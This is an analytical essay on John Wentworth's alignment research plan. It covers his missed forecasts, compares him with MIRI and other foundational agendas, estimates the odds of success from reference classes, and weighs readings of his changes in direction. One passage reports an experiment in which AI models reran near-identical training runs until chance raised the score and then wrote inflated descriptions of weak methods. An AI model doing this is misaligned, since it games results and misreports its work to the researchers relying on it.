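Wentworth considers deciding what to prove the bottleneck. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he gives the example of engineers who want to stop a secure device from leaking information by radio. They design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secret data, but an adversary still recovers some of the data using more complicated statistics. They should have required zero mutual information, which rules out every such attack. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is exactly zero, but anyone who picks up the signal learns whether the secret is 0, which is about 0.92 bits of information. The device would still leak this even if an AI produced a computer-checked proof that the correlation is zero.

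If proofs took up half of Wentworth and Lorell's time and AI made them instant, the two would become at most twice as productive. To become 3 times as productive, they would need to have spent two-thirds of their time on proofs, and for 4 times, three-quarters. In 2025 their main focus moved from natural latents to finding the next foothold, so the real share is probably below half, which is too low for faster proofs alone to provide a multiplier of 3 or 4.

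AI could still help the researchers choose concepts by showing them sooner which ones fail. If an AI had tried to prove their false resampling theorem in Lean, it might have exposed the flaw in days. A critic of the 2025 update thinks the researchers jump from a few examples to a general theory, when they should study particular words in detail, then similar words, and generalise slowly. If so, AI could help a lot, since it can work through thousands of examples quickly. But faster testing doesn't guarantee better ideas. In a discussion of Kwa's note, a product developer said that AI lets them test more ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

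The models also judge their own ideas unreliably. Owen and Bye found that both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their own reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. The models then wrote detailed descriptions of methods that did very little. A theorist who asked such a model for new concepts would have to check every one, and a proof checker cannot test whether a definition captures the right idea.

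AI might double the pair's output, or more than double it in months when they have a well-defined problem. That would improve their chances if AGI were still 10 years away, but the same AI is also bringing AGI closer.

### When to change strategy

In 2021, Wentworth planned to keep working on foundations until AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, then build an alignment method from whatever he understood by then. He argued in *The Plan* that engineers who don't know what they are aiming for can't tell whether a change is an improvement. They could keep extending a glider's range and never reach the Moon. He concluded that even partial progress on the foundations would be worth more than anything else he could do with the time.

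The rule is hard to follow when the forecast has two very different cases. In his slower case from 2024, AGI arrives around the end of 2034, so he should switch between late 2032 and mid-2033. In the faster case, criticality arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so he should have switched between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. The earliest of those dates is the day he published the estimate. He thought the slower case more likely, so he could reasonably carry on with theory, but anyone who waits until the faster case looks more likely may have very little time left.

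He may also have underestimated how long the last-minute method would take. In 2021 he said that with two years left, he would spend a few months making his algorithms for extracting abstractions more efficient and then apply them to interpretability. Those algorithms still don't exist. The most similar project so far, the image editor, took 3 to 4 months and failed. They might work faster in an emergency, but nothing in their practical work so far supports an estimate of less than 12 months.

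The 2025 update to *The Plan* no longer mentions 18 to 24 months. Wentworth writes that he and Lorell mostly plan to stay on foundations "until very late in the game". If time is short, they will hand some of the research to AI, but he expects human understanding to remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop". Epoch AI's experiment supports this, since the researchers had to know a lot about training methods to see how little the models had achieved.

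That is a good reason to keep studying foundations, but "very late" is much harder to check than a number of months. Wentworth could instead tie the switch to a public event, such as a leading AI company announcing that AI has doubled its rate of progress, an announcement Anthropic has now come close to making.

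## Choosing a fair comparison

Wentworth has missed several of the dates he forecast for his own work, but most people who make such forecasts do the same. Whether his record is unusually poor depends on whom we compare him with.

### How often people miss their own dates

In a classic study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students finishing undergraduate theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own worst-case estimate.

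Further experiments in the same paper suggest why. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about the steps ahead and rarely about how similar work had gone. They also blamed past delays on causes they didn't expect to recur. About 30% of students finished a short computer assignment by the date they had predicted. Recalling earlier assignments first raised that share only a little, but when the researchers made students base their predictions on those memories, it rose to about 60%. People who predicted somebody else's finishing date were too pessimistic, and anyone checking Wentworth's forecasts from outside could make the same mistake.

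By this standard, it was ordinary for Wentworth to miss his June 2022 deadline for the abstraction algorithms, but he missed it by an unusually long time. The students took 55.5 / 33.9 ≈ 1.6 times as long as they expected. If Wentworth had overrun by the same factor, his 202 days would have become about 331, and the algorithms would have been ready in early November 2022. Four years after that date, they still don't exist.

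He knew about the planning fallacy when he made the forecast. In *The Plan*, he allowed 18 to 24 months for an emergency alignment method that he estimated would take under 12. That safety margin was similar to the students' actual overrun. He doesn't seem to have added any margin for the algorithms.

A thesis is also a much safer project than a new theory. Thousands of students have written one, the university sets the requirements, and these students had nearly finished. Nobody knows whether the theory Wentworth wants can be found. Other people's attempts to build foundations for alignment are a closer comparison.

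### MIRI's new research directions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published its first agenda on the foundations of alignment in 2014 and started a new line of research alongside it in 2017. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that both aimed at "deconfusion", which means finding concepts that let people think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. A ten-year-old might ask what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞, and in 1700 the best mathematicians were just as confused. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which any student can now learn.

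MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas like "optimisation". Its researchers were looking for a new basis for learning systems that people could understand from the start. This basis would replace gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through small repeated adjustments. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions quickly, but kept the technical details private.

Soares set no dates, but he had high hopes. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". He also had a reason to expect faster progress than before, because the older work needed an unusual kind of mathematician, while good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work.

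Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas had also helped to start it, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Speed was part of the reason for stopping, because he thought a project moving too slowly to finish before AGI should make way for one with a real chance. A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress", although it was disappointed with the concrete results.

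MIRI was well funded, spending a little over $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020, yet it gave up on its favourite project after less than four years. Its theorists did produce other work. MIRI singled out Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering. Wentworth's record looks similar, with new concepts and theorems but not the result he set out to get. His failures are just easier to see because he works in public.

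### Why Wentworth expected to be faster

*The Plan*, published a year after MIRI's announcement, included an imagined critic who asked why Wentworth expected to go so much faster than MIRI had. Wentworth answered that MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions in slightly the wrong ways. He thought its researchers had mostly been trying to design an AGI with guaranteed properties, while he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats, companies and markets.

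Wentworth's main example was an agent that makes copies of itself. MIRI treated this as a problem about mathematical proof, in which an AI has to prove things about its successor to preserve certain guarantees. Wentworth treated it as a simple model of evolution. He would add small copying errors (mutations) and then check the model against how evolution really behaves. He expected a general theory to be easier to find than MIRI's, because biology, economics and machine learning already supply plenty of test data, and more useful, because it would apply to more kinds of system. He added that his criticism applied to some people at MIRI much more than others, and that MIRI was still the best organisation at this sort of work.

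Five years on, he seems to have been right to aim for generality, given how widely the theorems about natural latents apply. But there is little sign that the general theory was easier to find. The existing data could help only if he had tools to apply the theory to them, and he still doesn't. In March 2023, Chan and colleagues were already worried that the project had gone almost two years without a major empirical test. Researchers have found the theory's worst errors by checking proofs and running calculations, not by comparing it with bacteria or markets.

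Wentworth has kept going longer than MIRI did, but he hasn't reached his goal any sooner. Like Soares in 2018, he argued that slow progress in the past was a poor guide because there was something new about his approach. That can be true, but almost every new project has something new about it, including the ones that fail. Wentworth had good reasons to try a different approach, but they gave only weak support for expecting a paradigm in five years.

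### Two later plans

Erik Jenner, who co-wrote that March 2023 critique, had published his own plan six weeks earlier. In *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations* (2023), he set out to define what makes a good simplified description of a computation, such as the one inside a neural network. His main test was consistency, meaning that running the computation for one step and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying first and then running the simplified version for one step.

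Suppose a program adds 3 to a number at every step. A description that keeps only the last digit passes, because each last digit determines the next one. A description that keeps only the first digit fails, because 11 and 19 both start with 1, but 11 becomes 14 and 19 becomes 22. Two useless descriptions also pass, one that keeps everything and one that keeps nothing. Jenner therefore wanted the smallest description that could still predict whatever the user cares about.

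He had been thinking about the agenda for about two months, and he gave no dates. The best outcome he described was an efficient algorithm that finds good abstractions in any computation. He thought it more plausible that he would state the problem precisely and solve the cases that matter in practice. Failing that, he hoped the work would suggest new interpretability techniques. One of his worries was that there might be no neat theory of abstraction.

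Jenner did answer one of his open questions, whether a unique smallest description always exists. It does, but in the most important case the proof is trivial. The smallest description finishes the whole computation and keeps only the part of the answer that the user wants, which reveals nothing about how the computation works. Jenner had drafted a much longer proof before he noticed this. After mid-2023, his LessWrong posts were mostly about other research, such as detecting when a network uses an unusual mechanism and finding signs that a chess-playing network looks ahead. He now works at Google DeepMind.

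*ejenner's Shortform* lists his research mistakes over two years, including doing purely theoretical work without collaborators or good mentors when he had only about two and a half years of research experience. He doesn't name the agenda, but the description fits it. He had expected to be unusually good at this sort of research and still considered that plausible, but he didn't think the time was well spent. He thinks such work needs at least one of strong collaborators or mentors, good feedback from experiments, and a lot of experience to succeed, and ideally more than one. Wentworth has a collaborator and years of experience, but he has never had good feedback from experiments.

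Jenner also became less excited about other people's deconfusion research. A commenter pointed out that nearly all his changes of mind brought his views closer to those of the people around him. Jenner thought he had good reasons for the changes but accepted that his surroundings had probably influenced him somewhat. His change of direction is therefore only moderate evidence that this kind of theory is unpromising.

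Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of agency, did set dates. In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* (2023), he expected "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025 and gave himself a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 for a robust solution to alignment. He thought that if his view of agency was roughly right, a theory of abstraction was the last major piece missing. Once it existed, he could give many mathematicians and engineers well-defined technical problems, which he also wanted them to finish by 2030. A commenter thought even 2030 sounded late, given how soon AGI might arrive.

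In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (September 2025), Ruthenis quoted this forecast and wrote that he was "pretty satisfied" with how it was turning out. But he also gave up on solving the full alignment problem, because there was too much work that had to be done in sequence, too few people who could do it and too little time. He now wanted to build a system that compresses a huge amount of data into a model of the world people can read. They could then use the model to find another way to deal with the problem, for example by working out how to make people more intelligent. He thought building the system might take 3 to 5 years and should take less than a decade.

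His optimistic estimate runs from late 2028 to late 2030. The date has barely changed but the goal is much smaller, so someone who compared only the dates would conclude that he was on schedule.

It is hard to say whether he had his intermediate results by the end of 2025, because he never defined them. He divides the new agenda into three problems:

- Learning abstractions from data. He considers the theory well developed, but this is the problem that Wentworth and Lorell work on.
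- Recognising a familiar object when it turns up in a different part of the data. He had a clear idea of the problem but hadn't formalised it.
- Sorting raw data so that a system can start learning abstractions from it. He had only preliminary ideas.

That is a research plan with one promising part, and most people wouldn't call it solid results. In March 2026, Ruthenis was still working on the agenda and looking for funders, but he had published no new posts about it since September 2025.

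Jenner and Ruthenis are too few to show how often researchers on abstraction miss the dates they set, especially as only one of the two set any. Ruthenis also relies on Wentworth's theory, so a failure of that theory would hurt both his project and Wentworth's. But Jenner and Ruthenis both changed direction within about two years, which makes Wentworth's changes of direction look normal for the field.

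### Open problems in mathematics

Much of what Wentworth needs is mathematics, so another possible comparison is with how long mathematical problems stay open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, looked at well-known conjectures, both proved and unproved. The simplest model they couldn't reject was that an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of a proof each year, which means an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, the chance of a proof within 8 years is

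1 − e^(−0.01 × 8) ≈ 8%

Hisano and Sornette warned against relying on this figure, because the records are incomplete and the number of mathematicians has grown so much. It is probably too low for an ordinary problem, since a conjecture that someone proves in two weeks never becomes famous. It also comes from a time when people did all the proving. Lorell used AI to settle the conjecture about deterministic natural latents only 16 months after he and Wentworth offered a prize for it.

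Ruthenis is counting on the same effect if AI progresses fast enough. He thinks his agenda isn't far from being fully formal, and that AI could then reduce years of mathematical work to almost nothing. But both the old and new rates of progress apply to problems that have already been stated exactly, so we can't infer much from them about most of what Wentworth still needs.

### The 8-year estimate in two groups

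Adjusting a forecast by a comparison group takes three steps:

1. Choose the group, preferably before knowing what answer it will give.
2. Find out how its projects turned out, including any that nobody finished, and start from that result.
3. Adjust for what is different about the project in question, but cautiously, because the people in the group also had detailed reasons for their forecasts.

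If Wentworth overruns his 8-year estimate of December 2021 by the same factor as the thesis students, The Plan will take

8 × 55.5 / 33.9 ≈ 13.1 years

and finish in early 2035. About 30% of the students met their own dates, so he would have about a 30% chance of finishing by the end of 2029.

The second group consists of MIRI's 2017 project, Jenner's agenda and Ruthenis's original goal. None of the three succeeded, so there is no average overrun to multiply by. We can still estimate a success rate with Laplace's rule of succession. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after s successes in n attempts the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

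(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%

| | Student theses | Foundational alignment projects |
|---|---|---|
| Record | About 30% of 37 students finished on time | None of 3 projects reached its original goal |
| Chance of finishing by the end of 2029 | About 30% | Below 20% |
| Likely finishing date | Early 2035 | None |
| Chance of ever finishing | High | About 20% |

The 8-year estimate looks too optimistic compared with either group, but whether more time would help depends on which comparison is fair. If The Plan is like a thesis, Wentworth will probably finish it eventually, but AGI may come first. In 2021 he put his median for AGI between late 2031 and late 2036, so a finish in early 2035 would have given him roughly even odds of finishing before AGI. On this comparison, his published estimate of better than 50% was only a little too high. If The Plan is like the other alignment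 projects, it will probably fail even if AGI is decades away.

The 20% figure is very rough. Leaving out Jenner, who had only just started and gave no dates, raises it to 25%. The figure also depends on what counts as success. If any useful new theory counted, MIRI would have several successes and Wentworth would already have one.

Ruthenis faced the same problem of choosing a comparison group. He argued that the outside view favoured him because almost nobody had worked on his problem, so there was no long history of failure. A commenter thought he was overlooking researchers who study how computers can find programs that explain data, and who have suggested similar layered representations for decades. Ruthenis replied that any project sounds impossible if you describe it in terms of the wrong field, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding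 before there were cars.

He is right that a new method can make an old record irrelevant, but the car is an example of a new method that worked. A fair comparison would include every attempt to get around a hard problem with a new method, and most of those attempts are hard to find because they have been forgotten.

For The Plan, the alignment projects deserve more weight than the theses, even though there are only three. Like Wentworth, their researchers were looking for concepts that might not exist, while the students knew that a thesis was possible. Wentworth's progress since 2021 also supports this weighting, because the core concepts have already taken at least 5 / 3 ≈ 1.67 times as long as he forecast, slightly more than the students' average overrun, and they still aren't finished.

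## Deciding what missed dates and changed plans mean

Wentworth's missed dates show that he was too optimistic, but they are weak evidence about whether his research will succeed. Suppose 70% of workable projects miss their dates, the same share as the students' theses, and every hopeless project does. A miss then multiplies the odds that a project is hopeless by only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4. Missing a date by as much as Wentworth did is more worrying, but he also changed his plans along the way, which people do both when they are stuck and when they have learned something.

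### Three readings of the record

The mildest reading of a missed date is ordinary research uncertainty, meaning that the researchers can solve the problem with roughly their present methods but underestimated how many steps it would take. Progress also varies from year to year. In *My AGI safety research – 2025 review, '26 plans*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, compares his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and his research in 2025 to wading through mud.

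A bleaker reading is that the problem is intractable. There may be no neat theory that covers both "temperature" and "tree", or there may be one that two people can't find before AGI arrives. In either case, each new approach would handle the easy parts and get stuck on the same hard ones.

The most flattering reading is deconfusion, the kind of progress MIRI was hoping for in 2018. On this reading, Wentworth didn't know the right questions when he started, so finding better ones is a real result even if he hasn't answered them. His work on abstraction includes a good example, part of which Nate Soares of MIRI retold in March 2023:

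1. "What makes a concept natural?" is too vague to work on. People can only trade examples.
2. "Which quantities does the system conserve?" has a definite answer for a gas. But the laws of physics don't conserve the width of a window, and "window" still seems like a natural concept.
3. "What could you work out about this thing from its surroundings?" covers both cases. A thermometer touches only a few molecules of a gas, and someone who has forgotten one window in a building can guess its width and tint from the others.
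4. "Which latent variable satisfies mediation and redundancy, and with how much error?" is precise enough for people to prove theorems about it, or to find out that they were wrong.

None of these steps shows that an AI will share human concepts, but people can do mathematics with the last question that they couldn't do with the first. Deconfusion differs from a change of subject in that it lets people do new mathematics, explain what was wrong with the old question, and settle cases they used to argue about.

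The readings lead to different expectations:

| | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractable problem | Deconfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining problems | The same list gets shorter | The same hard items stay on it | Precise items replace vague ones |
| Estimated time left | Falls, but more slowly than planned | Stays level or grows | Jumps around, and may grow at first |
| Old obstacles | Mostly stay solved | Return under new names | Return in a more precise form, if at all |
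| Earlier results | Become parts of later ones | Fall away with each new approach | Concepts survive, though some theorems don't |
| Outsiders | Use the tools once they exist | Lose interest | Use the concepts before there are tools |

All three readings are compatible with missed dates and the lack of a working tool after five years. The intractability and deconfusion readings can also both be true. MIRI's researchers, for example, found useful new concepts but still gave up on their main project.

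Deconfusion is a poor defence of the forecasts themselves, though. If Wentworth didn't yet know in 2021 what the questions were, he had little basis for estimating that the core concepts would take 3 years.

### From human values to whatever an AI can express

In 2022 Wentworth stopped aiming only at human values and began to ask which goals an AI's own concepts could express. Besides human values, the candidate goals included corrigibility and "do what I mean".

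Wentworth had ignored corrigibility until then, partly because lists of what it required looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks, and partly because MIRI had found it incompatible with maximising expected utility, the standard model of rational choice. He also thought that an AI with human values would accept correction anyway, because people want it to. He understood Eliezer Yudkowsky to reply, in conversation, that if people value corrigibility, anyone who wants to specify human values mathematically has to specify corrigibility too. Wentworth reread MIRI's results and concluded that they mostly showed that a few quick fixes had failed.

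He didn't answer the old question of how an AI could learn human values correctly. He did partly dissolve the related question of which goal to choose, because researchers could look inside the AI to see which goals were available instead of deciding in advance. But looking requires the thermometer for abstractions, which he doesn't have, so he has set the question aside for now.

Wentworth may also have underestimated how much precision a goal needs. A commenter in 2022 accepted that an AI might learn the concept "tree" but said it could still disagree with people about whether a palm counts. Safety might depend on borderline cases like that. Wentworth replied that a concept is a cluster with a centre and a spread, which sharp definitions describe badly. The commenter answered that an AI's actions draw sharp boundaries anyway, and that slightly different training data could move them. This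 seems right, because an AI deciding whether it may switch off a simulated person has to choose yes or no, even if the simulation only partly fits its concept of a person.

### From selection theorems to singular learning theory

Chan and colleagues describe a selection theorem as a result of the form "a system under selection pressure X will develop property Y". They thought researchers could hope for one showing that many kinds of mind use natural abstractions. Wentworth guessed at the time that this theorem would apply to distributed systems shaped by local selection pressures, which would include brains and neural networks.

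His approach to this changed several times. In late 2022 he was working on the idea that grokking, a network's sudden switch from memorising examples to generalising, is literally a phase change, like water freezing. He warned that he might drop the idea within weeks. In the 2025 Update he was looking for general laws about how patterns get "burned in" to trained or evolved systems. He expected to need singular learning theory or something similar.

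Wentworth's question has stayed nearly the same throughout, and he has mostly changed the tools he uses to study it. He has neither answered the question nor shown it to be misconceived. One part of it has dropped out. In 2021 he planned to study modularity next, but it isn't among the problems he lists in the 2025 Update.

The new tool may leave out part of what selection theorems were for. Suppose a network has to learn whether an odd number of switches in a secret subset are on. Even after it has identified all but one of those switches, its guesses are no better than chance, so training gives it no sign that it is close. The idealised learner in basic singular learning theory would still find the answer because it tries every possible setting of the network. But selection theorems were about what real training and evolution tend to find. The commenter who raised this objection still thought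 the basic theory was a good place to start, and expected a more realistic version to focus on the routes between solutions.

### From theory to products and back

By the end of 2023, Wentworth thought natural latents had removed the main theoretical barrier, because they could handle approximation. He and Lorell turned to products so that users could tell them how well the theory worked. After the image editor failed and the work on fluids produced nothing notable, they went back to theory.

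They set aside the question of whether natural latents work on real systems. They also lost a good source of criticism: users who would notice when an attempt to move a head in a picture produced a smear. In the 2025 Update, Wentworth says they get feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems. That can expose mistakes, but he chooses the systems and often knows beforehand what the answer should look like, so the check is easier to pass than a user's would be.

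Wentworth also argues there that engineering mostly works well in fields where people already understand the foundations, and that trial and error is usually hopeless without that understanding. If he is right, returning to theory was sensible, but he had also misjudged how complete the theory was when he started on the editor.

### From natural latents to the next foothold

Of the changes in direction, this one comes closest to following an answer to the old question, which was what information a mind should keep if other minds are to share its concepts. Wentworth and Lorell have a good answer, with a proof, for systems that have a natural latent, but they have much less to offer for systems that don't.

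They made the next foothold their main focus before finishing the work on natural latents. The conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents was still open at the time, and Lorell settled it in August 2026. Wentworth still expects to get a little further with natural latents, and some of his new questions depend on them. For example, he can now separate local details from the information that matters far away, which leaves the problem of how to generate realistic local details. That problem is hard to even state without some definition of what matters far away.

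### How well each reading fits

The clearest comparison is between Wentworth's latest list of remaining problems and his reply to the gaps that Chan and colleagues published in March 2023. He agreed that the theorems relied too heavily on infinite limits, and said this had been a major focus for a couple of months. Natural latents largely fixed that problem by the end of the year. He also agreed that the theory didn't cover how minds represent abstractions. He said this had been his main work for the past month and probably would be in the near future, but it was still on his list almost three years later.

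He disagreed about a third gap, the choice of variables. He thought physics already provides a good way to divide up the world, because things mostly affect their neighbours, and that it would be strange to combine the states of five distant patches of space into one variable. A critic replied that physicists do something very similar when they describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it.

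The list hasn't simply got shorter, as it should under ordinary uncertainty. Some items have become more precise, which supports deconfusion. For example, the question about representation now includes the specific puzzle of why systems are so often drawn as boxes joined by wires. But a more precise question isn't necessarily easier, and this one has stayed open long enough to be some evidence of intractability.

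Wentworth's estimates of the time left are also evidence against ordinary uncertainty as the explanation. In December 2022 he thought The Plan needed another 7 years. In 2024, his estimate of the productivity he needed implied 30 to 40 years at the pair's current pace, assuming AGI was 10 years away. Some of the increase came from losing hope that other researchers would share the work, which isn't evidence of how hard the problem is. The rest is equally consistent with intractability and deconfusion.

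The best evidence that the mathematical side is intractable is that Wentworth met similar obstacles in 2021 and 2025. In 2021 he couldn't average over all the noisy variables in a realistic system because there were far too many combinations. In 2025 he couldn't efficiently generate a realistic boundary for a small region of such a system. These are different calculations, but both require an efficient way to handle a huge number of interacting variables.

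Human values are the other obstacle that has returned. A commenter on the 2025 Update argued that even an AI with the concept of human values might not apply it to new situations as people would, because how people do so depends on how human minds work. Its builders would have to aim it at something like "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer". The commenter doubted that an AI would learn this concept without being taught, or that anyone would know how to connect it to the AI's search process. Wentworth put value learning aside in 2022, but he will have to return to it if human values turn out to be the only safe goal.

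Earlier results have held up better than we would expect if the problem were intractable. Wentworth gave up the linear method and the maximum-entropy form, but he kept the central idea of the Telephone Theorem and restated it with natural latents. Information that travels a long way must be approximately conserved, so many places or times must contain copies of it. If it also makes distant parts independent of one another, it is all the information that travels that far. He and Lorell have since applied natural latents to the meanings of words and to Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computable explanation of their data. They seem to be building on earlier results, although nearly all of this work is still theoretical.

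The evidence from outsiders is mixed. Gillen and Harwood studied the mathematics closely enough to find its worst error, and Ruthenis built an agenda on it. Interpretability researchers, who were meant to benefit most, haven't taken it up. In a later review of the critique by Chan and two colleagues, one of the three wrote that people seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less than in 2023. The reviewer suggested several causes that have little to do with whether the theory is right. Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer mentored new researchers in MATS, a training programme, and other subjects, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, had attracted a lot of excitement. The reviewer also thought people might have quietly become more pessimistic.

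Ordinary uncertainty is the weakest explanation overall. Deconfusion fits the mathematics from 2021 to 2023 well, because Wentworth replaced a vague idea with a definition that other people could use and correct. It fits the period since then less well, and intractability is still a serious possibility for representation and for practical tools. The item about representation could help distinguish the two explanations. If Wentworth still can't state a theorem he wants to prove about it at the end of 2027, it will be hard to keep calling the delay deconfusion.

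### Should Wentworth have run more experiments?

Chan and colleagues complained about the lack of major empirical tests, and pointed out that in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. They thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on the hypothesis without his theory. For example, image networks with different designs often develop similar internal parts. But networks trained on certain kinds of algebra had learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

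Wentworth answered that he ran experiments to learn what was true, not to produce an impressive defence of his ideas. He felt he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but he couldn't yet tell whether an experiment on the remaining details would measure the right thing. Similarly, he said he kept his proofs informal because he didn't want to spend time making a result rigorous if he was going to replace its definitions.

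Wentworth was partly right about the proofs. He replaced the infinite-limit results with natural latents within a year, so polishing the old versions would mostly have been wasted effort. But his critics thought precision also helps a researcher find mistakes sooner, and the false resampling theorem of 2025 supports that view. They were also sceptical about leaving the details to others. Wentworth had written that he hoped a mathematician would clean up one of his results, and nobody had done so.

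His answer about experiments was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker every year, because anyone who waits until they are sure of measuring the right thing can wait forever. The networks that learned different representations also show that an experiment can be useful before the theory is finished, because it shows where the theory has to explain disagreement as well as agreement.

Wentworth himself had warned about this danger in December 2022. He noted that theory was going faster than expected and practice slower, and called that combination a "potential red flag" that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality. The difference was small enough that he wasn't too worried yet.

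A reader quoted the warning back to Wentworth in 2024 and suggested that getting results from deep learning might be most of the difficulty, in which case more theorems about other systems wouldn't be much progress. Wentworth said he tended to worry about the opposite problem, that findings about today's networks might not apply to later ones, especially if a future AI worked like a society of models talking to one another. Someone could then understand each model's words and still not know what the system would do.

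That is a good argument for wanting a general theory, but the theory still needs to be tested on something. The exact combination he warned about no longer exists, but only because the theory also fell behind schedule.

### Soares and the infinite number of windows

Nate Soares, a sympathetic critic, had come to a similar hope for natural abstractions years earlier at MIRI, and he once spent a delayed journey of about 36 hours questioning Wentworth about it. He admired Wentworth's intuitions and his willingness to tackle the whole alignment problem, but he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked at them closely.

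His simplest example concerned markets. Wentworth had argued that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent, because a market can turn down a certain gain without being inconsistent. Imagine that someone offers Alice and Bob two deals, one after the other:

- Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3.
- Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1.

If Alice and Bob must both agree to each deal, Alice blocks one and Bob blocks the other, even though accepting both would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares replied that capable enough people would take both deals, or arrange a payment between themselves. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, once Soares found an example this concrete.

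The more important dispute was about a theorem from before natural latents. It concerns an infinite collection of variables that are repeatedly redrawn one at a time, each based on the others. Some quantities never change during this process. Wentworth claimed that once you know these quantities, you can learn almost nothing more about the system from variables far enough along the sequence. Soares found an example where the result for infinitely many variables differed from what you would get by taking more and more of them, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. The theorem therefore didn't apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them.

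Soares noted that physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and break down at infinity, whereas this theorem worked only at infinity. He thought the flaw was fatal to the theorem as it stood, but that someone could probably repair the idea. Natural latents repaired it nine months later, because their errors have definite sizes in finite systems. By then, Wentworth had admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

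Natural latents only partly answer another of his objections, that if "window" means whatever you can infer about one window from all the others, you seem to need the concept before you can define it. With natural latents, the windows are the parts of the system and the concept is what they share, but someone still has to decide which objects are the parts. Wentworth thinks natural latents can help with grouping objects too, so this may be a gap in the theory rather than a circular definition.

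Soares's review supports deconfusion more than he intended, because he made a precise objection and the next version of the theory resolved it. The review also supports his complaint that Wentworth claimed more than he had shown.

### Too little progress from too few examples?

The commenter who compared the pair's progress with their own 2024 estimate appears to be Simon Skade, who did alignment research from 2022 to 2025. The commenter mentions spending five months studying language and orcas, and Skade published posts on both. The commenter asked for evidence that natural latents would help people direct an AI's goals.

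Skade compared Wentworth and Lorell to the followers of Aristotle whom Francis Bacon criticised in 1620 for jumping from a few observations to the most general principles instead of working up to them gradually. As an example, he thought Wentworth and Lorell had failed to distinguish an object, such as one particular tree, from a category, such as "tree". Students of formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, learn this distinction at the start.

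The theory can represent the difference between a particular tree and the category of trees. The parts of the system might be branches, or the same tree at different times, when the subject is a particular tree, and they would be different trees when it is the category. Using one definition for both could be an insight, as long as it reveals something new about each. So far, most of the worked examples are about dice, gases and similar systems, so following Skade's advice to study particular words in detail would be a good test.

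Wentworth was more positive about the pace. At the end of 2024 he wrote that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. He and Skade could both be right, because a project can exceed modest expectations and still be much too slow to finish before AGI. His claim is hard to check because he didn't publish a forecast in 2020. If it is true, his expectations must have risen steeply by December 2021, when he began making forecasts that his results didn't meet.

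### Robust bottlenecks

Wentworth's best defence of the changes is that he works on robust bottlenecks, which are problems people will have to solve whatever goal they choose for an AI. He thinks understanding abstraction is one of them. If there were a 40% chance that human values were the right goal, a tool that worked only for values would have a 40% chance of being relevant, but a theory that every goal required would be relevant whichever goal was right.

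This is a good defence of the change from value learning. It is a much weaker defence of the other changes, which concerned how to make progress on abstraction itself, because a bottleneck can be very important and still be impossible to remove.

The defence could also be used to excuse any outcome. If Wentworth changes his goal, he can say abstraction is still the bottleneck, and if a project fails, he can say this shows how badly people need a theory of abstraction. To avoid this, he has to accept that some results would count against him. One would be an interpretability method that reliably identifies an AI's goals without such a theory. Another would be a finished theory that didn't help, for example because AIs turned out to have no search process to retarget.

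Chan and colleagues raised a version of the first possibility. Mathematicians now define probability using measure theory, but people can do a lot of useful work without it. Pascal and Fermat were calculating odds in 1654, and Kolmogorov didn't publish the modern foundations until 1933. Similarly, understanding abstraction might be the proper foundation for alignment without being something researchers need first.

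Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect this to be clear to outsiders. In his view, people have to spend a long time failing at the basic problems of agency before they notice that they keep needing a theory of abstraction. That may be how he came to believe it, but it gives other people little they can check. Skade thinks natural latents are not much progress but agrees that natural abstraction is the most robust bottleneck. This agreement helps because a critic has less reason than Wentworth to see abstraction everywhere, but it supports only the choice of topic.

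### Lakatos's test

Philosophers of science have long argued about when researchers may change a theory to protect it from bad results. Around 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members don't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they can change. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

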